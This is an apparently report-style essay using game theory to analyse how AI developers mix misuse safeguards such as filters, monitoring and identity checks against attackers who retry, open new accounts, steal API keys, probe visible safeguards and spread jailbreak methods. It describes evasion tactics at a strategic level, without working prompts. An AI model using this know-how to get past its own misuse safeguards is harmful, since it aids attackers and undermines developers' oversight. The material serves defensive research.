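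Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic reports that the French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and that an extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner pays for this use and appears to be responsible for it. The developer can cancel a stolen key, but the attacker may have others.

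None of these reports gives the share of banned attackers who return. A developer would struggle to measure it, because an attacker who gives up looks the same as one who returns unnoticed.

### Ten attempts instead of one

In the example deployment, the developer's best mix against a single attempt uses the filter portfolio with probability 4/13 and the monitoring portfolio otherwise. This mix stops 11/13 of attempts, or about 85%. If a novice makes ten independent attempts and needs only one to succeed, the novice's chance of success depends on whether the developer draws a portfolio for every request or once for each account.

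If it draws for every request, each attempt fails with probability 11/13, so all ten fail with probability (11/13)¹⁰, or about 0.19. The novice therefore succeeds at least once with probability of about 0.81.

If the developer draws once per account, the novice faces the same portfolio ten times. The filter portfolio stops 95% of a novice's attempts and the monitoring portfolio stops 80%, so the probability that all ten fail is

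(4/13) × 0.95¹⁰ + (9/13) × 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.184 + 0.074 ≈ 0.26.

The novice now succeeds with probability 0.74. Drawing once per account is better for the developer because novices who get the filter portfolio face it on every attempt, and about 60% of them fail all ten. With a new draw for every request, almost every novice faces the weaker portfolio several times. The chance of failing all ten attempts is the tenth power of the chance of failing one, and the average of two tenth powers is larger than the tenth power of the average unless the two numbers are equal.

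The 4/13 mix is no longer the best one. To find the new solution, the developer raises every entry in the payoff matrix to the tenth power:

| Portfolio | Novice, all ten fail | Criminal group, all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.599 | 0.021 |
| Monitoring | 0.107 | 0.434 |

The two columns give the same expected payoff when the developer uses the filter portfolio with probability 0.36 instead of 0.31. This mix guarantees about 0.285, compared with 0.846 for a single attempt. The old mix would guarantee 0.259, so changing the probabilities helps only a little. Randomising now matters more, because the best fixed choice, the monitoring portfolio, guarantees only 0.107 against ten attempts. Against a single attempt it guaranteed 0.80, almost as much as the mix.

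Even a strong portfolio offers less protection if attackers can keep trying. A novice who faces the filter portfolio succeeds with probability 0.05 on one attempt, 0.40 within ten attempts and 0.99 within ninety.

#### Bans and new accounts

This calculation undervalues monitoring, because a banned account can't make its remaining attempts. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds and b the probability that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The attacker makes another attempt only after failing without a ban, which has probability r = (1 − s)(1 − b). The probability of success within ten attempts is then

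s(1 + r + r² + … + r⁹).

If b under the monitoring portfolio equals monitoring's invented score (0.2 for novices and 0.8 for criminal groups), the novice's chance of success against that portfolio falls from 0.89 to 0.55, and the criminal group's from 0.57 to 0.10. With bans included, the best mix uses the filter portfolio with probability 0.44 and guarantees about 0.52, which is almost twice the guarantee without bans but still far below 0.846.

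All of this assumes the attacker has only one account. Opening a new account gets around a ban and gives the attacker a newly drawn portfolio to try. A novice who opens ten accounts and makes one attempt on each succeeds with probability 0.81, the same as if the developer drew a new portfolio for every request. If there are no bans, a novice with three accounts who makes ten attempts on each succeeds with probability of about 0.98.

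A novice who has failed on one account has a good reason to open another. Failures are more common under the filter portfolio, so each one raises the probability that the account has that portfolio. This probability starts at 31% and reaches 71% after ten failures.

Identity checks therefore stop some attackers directly and also protect the randomisation. The payoff matrix counts only the attempts that verified access stops, so it undervalues verified access if checks also limit the number of accounts per person. Stolen keys weaken this protection, since each new key gives the attacker another draw under someone else's identity.

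Ten real attempts are rarely independent, because some requests succeed more easily than others, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attacks on an unprotected model. An attacker who sends much the same request ten times probably gains less than these figures imply, while one who learns from each refusal may gain more.

### What attackers learn by probing

Attackers can often work out which safeguards they face, because a developer has to make some of them visible. Customers notice identity checks, and a ban suggests that somebody is monitoring accounts. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when a filter has sent their request to a weaker model. A developer could hide such signs, but then legitimate users would not know why the service had refused them or given a worse answer.

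Attackers who have more than one method benefit from knowing which portfolio they face. In the earlier example with equal numbers of novices and criminal groups, the groups can run a campaign or send a disguised single request. The developer's best mix stops 77.6% of either attack as long as the groups don't know which portfolio they face. If they find out, they run campaigns against the filter portfolio and send disguised requests to the monitoring portfolio. Each portfolio stops only 68% of the attack it handles worst, so the developer's score against criminal groups is 0.68 whatever probabilities it uses in the mix.

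Its average score against all attackers then falls from 0.833 to 0.785, below the 0.815 that the filter portfolio alone would score. In this example, once the criminal groups can identify the portfolio, the developer does better with a fixed choice than with a random one.

#### How discoveries spread

A method that one skilled attacker finds may soon be available to everyone. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents to carry out most of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. A criminal group that found one way into an AI company tried it on about thirty others in four days.

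This evidence concerns attacks that people carry out with a model, but methods of getting past a model's safeguards can spread too. Suppose novices in the example deployment learn to send the disguised request. The developer then patches the filter, which raises the filter's score against that request from 0.6 to 0.9. With equal numbers of novices and criminal groups, and attackers who can't identify the portfolio, the best solutions are:

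| Situation | Probability of filter portfolio | Average effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Only criminal groups know the disguised request | 0.60 | 0.833 |
| Novices copy it | 0.60 | 0.776 |
| The developer patches the filter | 0.92 | 0.818 |

The patch doesn't restore all the lost protection because it does nothing for accounts without the filter. It also changes the best mix considerably, so a developer that patches its safeguards has to solve the game again.

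A fixed profile can't represent this spread, because a novice may be able to do next month what only a criminal group can do today. An analyst could allow for this by giving every type of attacker access to every known attack. That would be more cautious, but it would exaggerate the threat from novices until each method spread.

### How long it takes to defeat safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's protection against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the later one's, about 40 times as long. The attack on the earlier system used a publicly known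 weakness, while the attack on the later one required a new discovery.

A comparison of two systems doesn't establish a general trend. AISI found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks, and that a model with strong protection against biological misuse could be much easier to defeat on other subjects. More capable models were not clearly more robust. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying its defences. Its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

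More recent results are also uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, compares the cost of defeating the safeguards of four leading models. Testers defeated those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to attacks that the testers didn't try and a determined attacker finds later.

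Automation may also make hours of expert work a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software searches for jailbreaks, attackers may mainly need computing power instead of expert time.

These measurements don't fit easily into a payoff matrix. A score of 0.95 means that one attempt in twenty gets through, and that this rate stays constant over time. But a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat may stop nearly everything for seven hours and very little afterward, because repeating an attack takes much less effort than finding it. Estimating risk from search time requires a different kind of model.

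#### The race to patch

Developers also respond to attacks. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic used its analysis of the 832 accounts to improve the filters and internal probes that detect high-risk activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group passes on what it learns so that Google can change its filters and models. AISI says some safeguards have improved partly because universal jailbreaks are found and fixed faster. None of this works for an open-weight model, because users can download and run their own copies, which the developer can't patch.

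The speed of a patch matters most when attackers know about the weakness. Suppose a portfolio normally stops 85% of attempts, but only 30% in the gap between the discovery of a new attack and the patch, and these gaps take up a tenth of the year. If attempts arrive evenly, the portfolio stops 79.5% of them. If word spreads and half of the year's attempts fall within the gaps, it stops only 57.5%. A developer could therefore gain more from patching faster than from adding another safeguard, but the method has no row for a faster patch.

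A developer could list a response team as a safeguard with its own cost. Its score would be hard to set, however, because the team would mainly help by keeping the other safeguards' scores from falling.

### Predicting attackers from their past behaviour

Game theorists have developed tools for defenders who face the same attackers repeatedly. One approach fits a model to the attackers' past choices instead of assuming that they always choose the best option.

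Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, studied repeated attacks with a game about poaching. Online volunteers played poachers who chose one of 25 areas of a park, nine of which had a ranger. They could see how many animals each area held and how likely a ranger was to be there, but not where the rangers were. Each group played five rounds over several weeks, and the researchers used the earlier rounds to predict the poachers' behaviour and plan the next patrols. On average, 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

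Kar and colleagues started from an existing model called SUQR. It gives each target i a score

sᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ,

where xᵢ is the probability that a ranger covers the target, Rᵢ the attacker's reward for success and Pᵢ the penalty for getting caught. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ come from past attacks. The attacker then chooses target i with probability

qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Targets with higher scores attract more attacks, but every target attracts some. The defender chooses the patrols that do best against these predicted probabilities.

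Suppose criminal groups in the example deployment choose each attack with probability proportional to exp(10m), where m is its miss rate. Against the filter portfolio, about 83% of them would run a campaign and the rest would choose the worse attack, a disguised request. The portfolio would then stop about 71% of their attempts, compared with 68% if they all ran campaigns. The developer would lose this small advantage as the groups learned from their mistakes.

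The poachers in the data avoided the most heavily guarded areas but often attacked moderately guarded ones. The basic model fit the data badly because its single constant weight on ranger coverage couldn't describe both habits. The fitted weight was positive, which implied that poachers preferred well-guarded areas. Kar and colleagues prove that with a positive weight, the model recommends a fixed patrol plan instead of a random one, which would be disastrous against real poachers who could learn it.

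Their own model, SHARP, makes three changes. It allows for people misjudging probabilities, so a 20% chance of meeting a ranger might feel higher or lower. It takes into account whether a poacher's last attack succeeded, because successful poachers tended to choose similar areas again. It also uses similarities between areas to predict behaviour in situations poachers haven't yet faced. SHARP did better than the existing models in every round, by the most in the early ones. Surprisingly, simple models designed for a single attack did better than some newer models designed for repeated ones.

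Kar and colleagues conclude that models of poacher behaviour fail in the early rounds because poachers have seen too few kinds of defence, not because they have made too few attacks. A developer that has always filtered every account has the same problem, because its records don't show how attackers behave without the filter. Another year of the same records won't help. A mixed strategy can also serve as an experiment that produces the missing evidence, because it assigns accounts at random to different portfolios.

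Relying on such a model to choose safeguards would still be risky. The volunteers always chose from the same 25 areas and had one attack per round. They couldn't invent a new kind of attack, retry immediately or open another account. A model fitted to their choices can predict which known target they will pick next, but not when somebody will discover a new method.

### Learning without knowing who comes next

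*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who chooses a new mixed strategy in each round. An attacker sees that strategy and responds with the attack that suits them best. The defender knows the possible attacker types and their payoffs, but doesn't know how common each type is or try to predict which will come next.

One measure of the defender's success is regret, which is the total payoff the defender would have got by using the best single mixed strategy in every round against the same attackers, minus the total it actually got. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero, and in the long run the defender does about as well as if it had known the mix of attackers from the start.

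The bound depends on what the defender sees after each round. With T rounds, n targets and k attacker types, regret is at most of the order of

√(T n² k log(nk)) if the defender learns the attacker's type, and

T^(2/3) n k (log(nk))^(1/3) if it sees only which target was attacked.

Both expressions grow more slowly than T, but they differ greatly in practice. With three attacks and two types, as in the example deployment, the bound on average regret falls to 0.05 after about 13,000 rounds if the developer can identify types, and after about 3 million if it can't. These figures are only rough, because they ignore a constant factor and a choice of portfolios isn't a standard security game. A busy service could plausibly record 13,000 attempts, but 3 million is a lot even for a large one.

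The guarantee holds only if the list of attacker types is complete. Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can have low regret if attackers of any kind may appear. In their proof, a defender chooses a number between 0 and 1 each round, and does well only if the number falls within a range set by that round's attacker. Each attacker's range is one half of the previous attacker's. The defender can't know which half, so it loses half the rounds on average. Yet the ranges all overlap, so a single number would have worked in every round. The average regret therefore stays at one half however long the game continues.

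New ways to get past a model's safeguards create much the same difficulty, because each one effectively adds an attacker type. Real attackers are surely less perverse than the ones in the proof, but a developer can't write down the payoffs of an attack that nobody has discovered.

Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, in *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, prove a guarantee for a defender who knows neither the payoffs nor how attackers behave. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result if they use the usual standard in this kind of learning, which compares the defender with the best fixed plan against the attacks that happened. Balcan and colleagues use a more demanding standard that also considers how the same attackers would have responded to a different plan. Their standard is more relevant to misuse safeguards because a stronger filter's value depends on whether attackers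 would switch to another method, as well as on how many past attacks it would have stopped.

Another weak point is that a developer may never notice a successful misuse, especially if the attacker's requests look ordinary, whereas an airport knows when it has been attacked. Balcan and colleagues' method for a defender with limited information needs to check only one target at a time, but the check must be accurate. A developer that learned only from the attempts it caught could keep strengthening the safeguards that already worked.

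Attackers also need time to observe the defence before they can respond. One version of the method allows for this by changing the mixed strategy only about once every √T rounds on average, or roughly every 110 attempts in a run of 13,000. A developer could make changes that often, though adding or removing monitoring staff is harder than switching a filter on or off.

The guarantee also assumes that each attacker does what benefits them most in the current round. If the defender learns each attacker's type, the bound holds even when an opponent chooses the next attacker after seeing the defender's past strategies. If the defender sees only which targets are attacked, Balcan and colleagues assume that the order of attackers was fixed in advance, which is implausible for attackers who change their methods after a ban. Neither result covers an attacker who deliberately wastes a few attempts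 to draw the developer's attention to the wrong place.

The defender with limited information also has to use some rounds to try strategies for what they reveal, even if they protect poorly. A developer might accept that for spam or small scams, where one more successful attack does limited harm, but it could hardly justify weakening its protection against biological weapons to learn who would exploit the gap.

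## When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

The calculations so far have assumed that an attacker's gain equals the developer's loss, which is rarely accurate. A false refusal harms a legitimate user without helping any attacker, and a long campaign takes a criminal group weeks of work without benefiting the developer. A thief may also earn far less from a crime than the victims lose. Some of these differences don't affect the zero-sum solution, but others can lead the developer to choose the wrong portfolio.

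### Costs that leave the solution intact

Suppose portfolio i causes a constant rate of false refusals, and the developer values the resulting harm at cᵢ on the same scale as effectiveness. The developer's payoff is then Aᵢⱼ − cᵢ, where Aᵢⱼ is the portfolio's effectiveness against attack j, but the attacker still cares only about Aᵢⱼ. We can make the game zero-sum by adding cᵢ to the attacker's payoff. If the developer uses portfolio i with probability xᵢ, this adds the same expected amount, Σᵢ xᵢcᵢ, to the attacker's payoff from every attack, so the attacker's best replies don't change. The developer can therefore subtract cᵢ from row i of the matrix and solve the game as before, whether the players move together or the developer commits first.

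In the example deployment, suppose false refusals reduce the filter portfolio's value to the developer by 0.05, and the monitoring portfolio causes none. The filter portfolio's entries fall to 0.90 against the novice and 0.63 against the criminal group. The guarantee falls from 0.846 to 0.831, but the best mix still uses the filter portfolio with probability 4/13. That probability is chosen to make both attacks equally attractive, and attackers don't care about false refusals. The developer drops the filter portfolio only when the loss exceeds 0.15, because the monitoring portfolio is then better against both attacks. A developer that knows the proportion of each type of attacker would respond to smaller losses. With a loss of 0.05, it should choose the filter portfolio only if novices make up more than 74% of attackers, up from 62% without false refusals.

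A similar argument covers losses that depend only on the attack. Suppose attack j costs the developer dⱼ in staff time whether or not it succeeds. If the attacker chooses attack j with probability qⱼ, the developer's expected payoff falls by Σⱼ qⱼdⱼ whichever portfolio it chooses, so the ranking of portfolios and the Nash equilibria stay the same. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), which models a defender choosing how to classify traffic, uses this result to let the defender's loss from an attack differ from the attacker's reward. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) and *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) call games that differ only by such terms strategically equivalent.

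The attacker's own costs need slightly different treatment, because they do affect which attack the attacker prefers. If attack j costs the attacker kⱼ, the developer can find its Nash strategies by solving the zero-sum game with entries Aᵢⱼ + kⱼ, as if the developer gained whatever the attacker spent. By the argument above, this imaginary gain doesn't affect which portfolio the developer prefers.

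It does matter if the developer commits first, because its mix then influences which attack it faces. Suppose the criminal group that can run a campaign or send a disguised single request must pay 0.08 of the value of a success to run a campaign. The developer's Nash mix now uses the filter portfolio with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6. The developer still stops 77.6% of attacks on average, the same as when campaigns were free, because the group still runs campaigns 40% of the time. But the group is indifferent between the two attacks at this mix, so if the developer commits to using the filter portfolio very slightly less often, the group will always prefer disguised requests, and the developer will stop about 80.8% of those.

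Attack-only terms can also change the best strategy to commit to. In a game that Korzhyk and colleagues describe, the leader always gets exactly 1 more from its first option than from its second, and always gets 2 more if the follower chooses the follower's second option. As in An and Tambe's example, the leader gains by committing to a coin toss, getting 2.5 instead of 1. The leader would have no reason to toss the coin without the 2 that depends only on the follower's choice.

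### When attackers and society value attacks differently

Simple adjustments can handle no more than additive costs like these. A game is strategically zero-sum if some positive weighted sum of the two players' payoffs equals a term that depends only on the defender's choice plus a term that depends only on the attacker's. Korzhyk and colleagues show that security games can fall outside even this wider class.

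The counterexample has three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 from hitting any unguarded target. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target. Each gets 0 otherwise. Suppose we multiply the defender's payoffs by u and the attacker's by v, then add them to form a single table. If each entry in that table is the sum of a row term and a column term, the two diagonals of any two-by-two block must have the same sum. For the first and second targets, this requires u + 2u = 2v, and for the first and third, u + 3u = 2v. Both equations hold only if u is 0.

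Two cautious strategies that coincide in zero-sum games also differ here. To minimise the attacker's best result, the defender guards each target a third of the time. To maximise its own worst result, it guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly its minimax strategies, the ones that minimise the attacker's best result.

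#### The proof, applied to portfolios

Let Lⱼ be society's loss and Gⱼ the attacker's gain if attack j succeeds, both positive, and let mⱼ(x) be the miss rate of the developer's mix x against that attack. If the attacker chooses attack j with probability qⱼ, the developer wants to minimise Σⱼ qⱼLⱼmⱼ(x). Now define a second attacker mix,

rⱼ = λqⱼLⱼ/Gⱼ,

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting gives

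Σⱼ qⱼLⱼmⱼ(x) = (1/λ) Σⱼ rⱼGⱼmⱼ(x).

The developer's best replies to q in the real game are therefore its best replies to r in a zero-sum game where it loses Gⱼ when attack j succeeds. The attacker's payoffs are the same in both games, and q and r use the same attacks, so q is a best reply to x exactly when r is. Each equilibrium (x, q) of the real game corresponds to an equilibrium (x, r) of the zero-sum game. The developer can find its Nash strategies by minimising w subject to Gⱼmⱼ(x) ≤ w for every attack j.

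This argument doesn't depend on guards or targets, so it works for any matrix of portfolios and attacks. The developer needs to fill the matrix with the attacker's valuations, not society's losses. Society's losses change how often each attack occurs in equilibrium, but not the developer's mix.

The proof requires that a successful attack causes the same loss Lⱼ to the defender and the same gain Gⱼ to the attacker whichever portfolio it got past. It also doesn't allow a portfolio cost such as cᵢ. With that cost included, the reweighting would change how much false refusals count relative to attacks. The change would depend on the attacker's mix through λ, so a single zero-sum matrix would no longer represent the game.

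#### When a commitment is also a Nash strategy

A developer often doesn't know whether attackers can observe its mix. This matters less if the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this is always true in security games where the attacker hits one target and a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. In their model, such a strategy remains an equilibrium strategy however likely the attacker is to observe the defence.

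The condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each guard covers one target, but not for air marshals, who must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender would much rather have the attacker hit target 1 than target 2, but the attacker prefers target 2 if the first pair gets too much protection. The defender's best commitment is therefore to cover each pair half the time. The attacker then hits target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If both players move at once, the guard always covers the first pair, because the attacker never wants to hit targets 3 or 4. The attacker then hits target 2, and the defender gets −2.

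Such conflicts were uncommon in randomly generated games with ten targets. When one guard covered two or three targets at a time and the attacker hit only one, the best commitment was also a Nash strategy in more than 94% of games.

For portfolios, the corresponding condition is that the developer can make its safeguards less effective against any one attack without making them less effective against the others. It could perhaps do this by making a filter ignore one topic, but it could hardly do it with identity checks, which affect every attack at once. Attackers would also have to believe that the developer had lowered its protection. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an air marshal could in principle travel as a civilian on part of a tour, but would then have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking. A developer would likewise have to let through misuse that it could have stopped.

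The result also fails when an attacker hits several targets at once. In another of the paper's examples, the defender has one guard and an attacker hits two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked guarded. For each of the other two targets, the losses are 3 and 0. If both players move at once, the defender leaves the first target open because guarding it reduces the loss by only 1. The attacker always hits it, and the defender's expected loss is 12.5. If the defender instead commits to guarding the first target two thirds of the time, it can steer both attacks to the other targets and reduce its expected loss to 5. In the random games, the two strategies often differed once the attacker could hit two or three targets. A criminal group that runs a campaign on one account and sends disguised requests from another is attacking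 several targets at once, so a developer facing it does need to know what the group can observe.

### What commitment is worth in the example deployment

Suppose a single attacker can carry out either the novice's attack or the criminal group's and values them equally. Society loses 10 if the novice's attack succeeds and 1 if the criminal group's does. All these numbers are invented. Because the attacker values the attacks equally, the matrix doesn't change, and the developer still uses the filter portfolio with probability 4/13. Whichever attack the attacker chooses then succeeds with probability 2/13.

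If the players move at the same time, the attacker chooses the novice's attack with probability 4/29, which makes the developer indifferent between its portfolios. Expected harm is

(2/13) × (10 × 4/29 + 1 × 25/29) ≈ 0.345.

If the developer commits first and the attacker breaks the tie in the developer's favour, the attacker chooses the less harmful attack, and expected harm is 2/13, or about 0.154. The developer can avoid relying on that tie-break by using the filter portfolio with probability 0.32 instead of 0.308, which makes the criminal group's attack strictly better for the attacker and raises expected harm only to 0.157.

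The advantage is fragile, however. If the attacker slightly prefers the novice's attack after all, harm rises tenfold. The developer can protect itself against this mistake by using the filter portfolio more often:

| Probability of filter portfolio | Harm from criminal group's attack | Harm from novice's attack | Attacker switches to novice's attack if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/13 | 0.154 | 1.54 | 1.0 times as much |
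| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.6 times as much |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 6.4 times as much |

A developer that is unsure what attackers want might sensibly accept an expected harm of 0.20 or even 0.32 instead of aiming for 0.154.

The calculation also assumes a single attacker who can switch between the two crimes. If novices and criminal groups are separate attackers with only one kind of attack each, commitment can't steer either group to a different attack. With equal numbers of each, the 4/13 mix calculated for a single attacker leads to an expected harm of 0.85 per attempt, about twice the 0.41 from the filter portfolio alone. With separate groups, the filter portfolio is the best choice whenever novices make up more than 14% of attackers.

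Commitment also has no effect on attackers who can't see it, so a hidden safeguard can stop an attacker but can't steer one towards a less harmful attack. Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that weakened its help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user, Simon Willison writes on his weblog. Fortune (2026) reports that after researchers objected, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe. A visible fallback still isn't quite a commitment, because it reveals which safeguard caught the attacker but not the developer's probabilities.

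### Requests that serve both attack and defence

The equivalence results assume that stopping an attack is good for the defender. Dual-use requests, which people make for both legitimate and harmful purposes, can violate this assumption. A request to find flaws in software could come from a security team that wants to fix them or a criminal who wants to break in. The same problem arises in biology, where scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

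Suppose 100 break-ins a year would depend on the model's help, and a filter prevents 60 of them. The filter also stops security teams from finding flaws, and fixing those flaws would have prevented 80 break-ins by attackers who don't use the model. The filter scores 0.6 in the payoff matrix, but it causes 20 more break-ins than it prevents. The reweighting proof fails here because Lⱼ would be negative, which would make rⱼ a negative probability. Comparing only the largest affordable portfolios fails too, because adding a safeguard can now make protection worse.

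One response is to base access on who is asking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and describes more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

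Anthropic has since drawn finer distinctions, and as of October 2026 its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access for security work. The first allows defensive work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. The second allows organisations to run authorised test attacks on systems, and the third covers tests on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Every tier still prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data. Vetting can't remove the conflict entirely, because approved accounts become more valuable to steal. This is presumably why Anthropic requires strong login protection and, for the first tier, plans to stop accepting long-lived API keys on December 15.

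A developer can also separate the two uses by limiting what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which the model runs in the background and the customer sees only a result, such as a suggested patch, so customers can't prompt the model to write an attack. In the payoff matrix, this is close to adding a new portfolio that helps defenders and gives attackers very little, which would be better than adjusting a filter's strictness.

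### Giving defenders access first

The restricted release of Mythos Preview also gave defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how long such a head start should last. In its game, an AI developer decides when attackers get a new model, and then a defender and an attacker race over flaws in software. The race is zero-sum, but the developer is not part of it and weighs the defender's losses against the downside of delaying the release.

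Each round lasts a week. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11% of users then install it each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. At each step, a player succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 simulate a panel of five security experts to estimate them from benchmark results.

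On these estimates, equal access favours the attacker because the defender has more steps to complete. With Mythos Preview, finding a flaw succeeds with probability 0.31 per round and writing an exploit with probability 0.26, so the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or 7 rounds. The defender needs about 10 rounds with the same model. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs about 12, so the defender can usually ship a fix first.

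In the full game, giving both sides better models made attacks more frequent but barely changed the defender's losses. For Mythos Preview and two software flaws, the best head start for the defender was 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, this head start reduced the defender's losses by about a quarter and the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

This result supports a head start more convincingly than it supports a specific number of days. A head start was best in 80% to 95% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the estimated probabilities, but its length depends on an assumed cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues could not base on public data. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 rounds.

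The game also treats all defenders as one player who gets access immediately. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that under selective access, AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest models. A hospital without access benefits when a software company fixes a product the hospital uses, but it gets no help with flaws in its own systems.

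Landolt and colleagues' model also doesn't include filters, which they leave for future work. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9, only 63 days after it announced Project Glasswing. Fable 5's filters still withheld most of its hacking ability from the public, so the head start didn't simply end with the release.

### Legitimate users who respond to safeguards

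Sending a blocked request to a weaker model can reduce the harm to legitimate users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, while many dual-use biology requests and a narrow set about frontier AI development go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer.

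An attacker who gets the weaker answer may still benefit from it. If that answer is worth a tenth as much as the one the attacker wanted, a filter's score in the example deployment falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The filter portfolio's score against novices falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, because its other safeguards also stop some attempts. A legitimate user may still get most of what they need from the weaker answer. Rerouting therefore eases the conflict between safety and usefulness, provided the weaker model is much less helpful to attackers than to everyone else.

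The loss from false refusals is harder to treat as a constant because users react to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* includes a penalty for false alarms but assumes that the people who trigger them don't act strategically. Users of Fable 5 can edit a blocked message and try again, switch to another model or apply for verified access. AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person security research site, reports applying for verified access after a refusal and getting approval in under four hours.

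These reactions can mislead a developer that watches only its false refusal rate. Suppose a filter never blocks a service's 900 ordinary users but blocks its 100 biologists half the time. If everyone makes one request, the false refusal rate is 5%. If 80 of the biologists then give up and leave, the rate drops to 1.1%, although the filter is exactly as strict as before. Refusal rates on general traffic don't measure how much work never reached the service. Even after narrowing its biology filters, Anthropic doesn't recommend its Fable models for professional biology research. It offers vetted life scientists a separate route to the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

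The zero-sum method can handle some of this. If users respond only to the developer's mix x, the cost becomes a function c(x), and the attacker's replies don't change. The developer can then choose the x that maximises worst-case effectiveness minus c(x), even if c(x) isn't a simple average of the portfolios' costs.

The method fails when legitimate users react to safeguards in ways that change what attackers can do. Users who reword blocked requests look more like attackers probing the filter, which makes monitoring less accurate. When users move to verified accounts, there are more accounts worth stealing. The effectiveness scores are then no longer fixed, because they depend on how users respond to the safeguards.

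### Attackers who would rather not attack

A zero-sum attacker always attacks, because any chance of harming the defender is worth taking. Real attackers also lose something by attacking, so they can decide that an attack isn't worthwhile. If they lose k on each attempt and gain 1 from a success, they don't attack when every available attack has a miss rate below k.

Suppose k is 0.17. The filter portfolio alone lets through 32% of the criminal group's attempts, and the monitoring portfolio alone lets through 20% of the novice's, so each leaves one attack worth making. The 4/13 mix lets through 15.4% of either attacker's attempts, which is below k, so neither attacks. Solving the zero-sum game therefore gives the right mix but understates its benefit, because the successful attacks it predicts would not happen.

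If k is 0.45, the zero-sum method wastes money. Portfolio 5, which has refusal training, logging and monitoring, costs 7 units and lets through at most 40% of attempts. That is below k, so it would already deter everyone. The zero-sum method would still use all 10 units, and the extra 3 would improve its score without deterring anyone else.

To deter attacks, a developer has to commit to maintaining safeguards even when they appear to be doing nothing, and attackers have to know that it will. A developer that responds only to current attacks has no reason to keep paying for safeguards or accepting false refusals when nobody attacks. Once it removes the safeguards, attacking becomes worthwhile again.

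In practice, attackers may spend most of their effort finding a way past a well-protected model's safeguards. Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such attacks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

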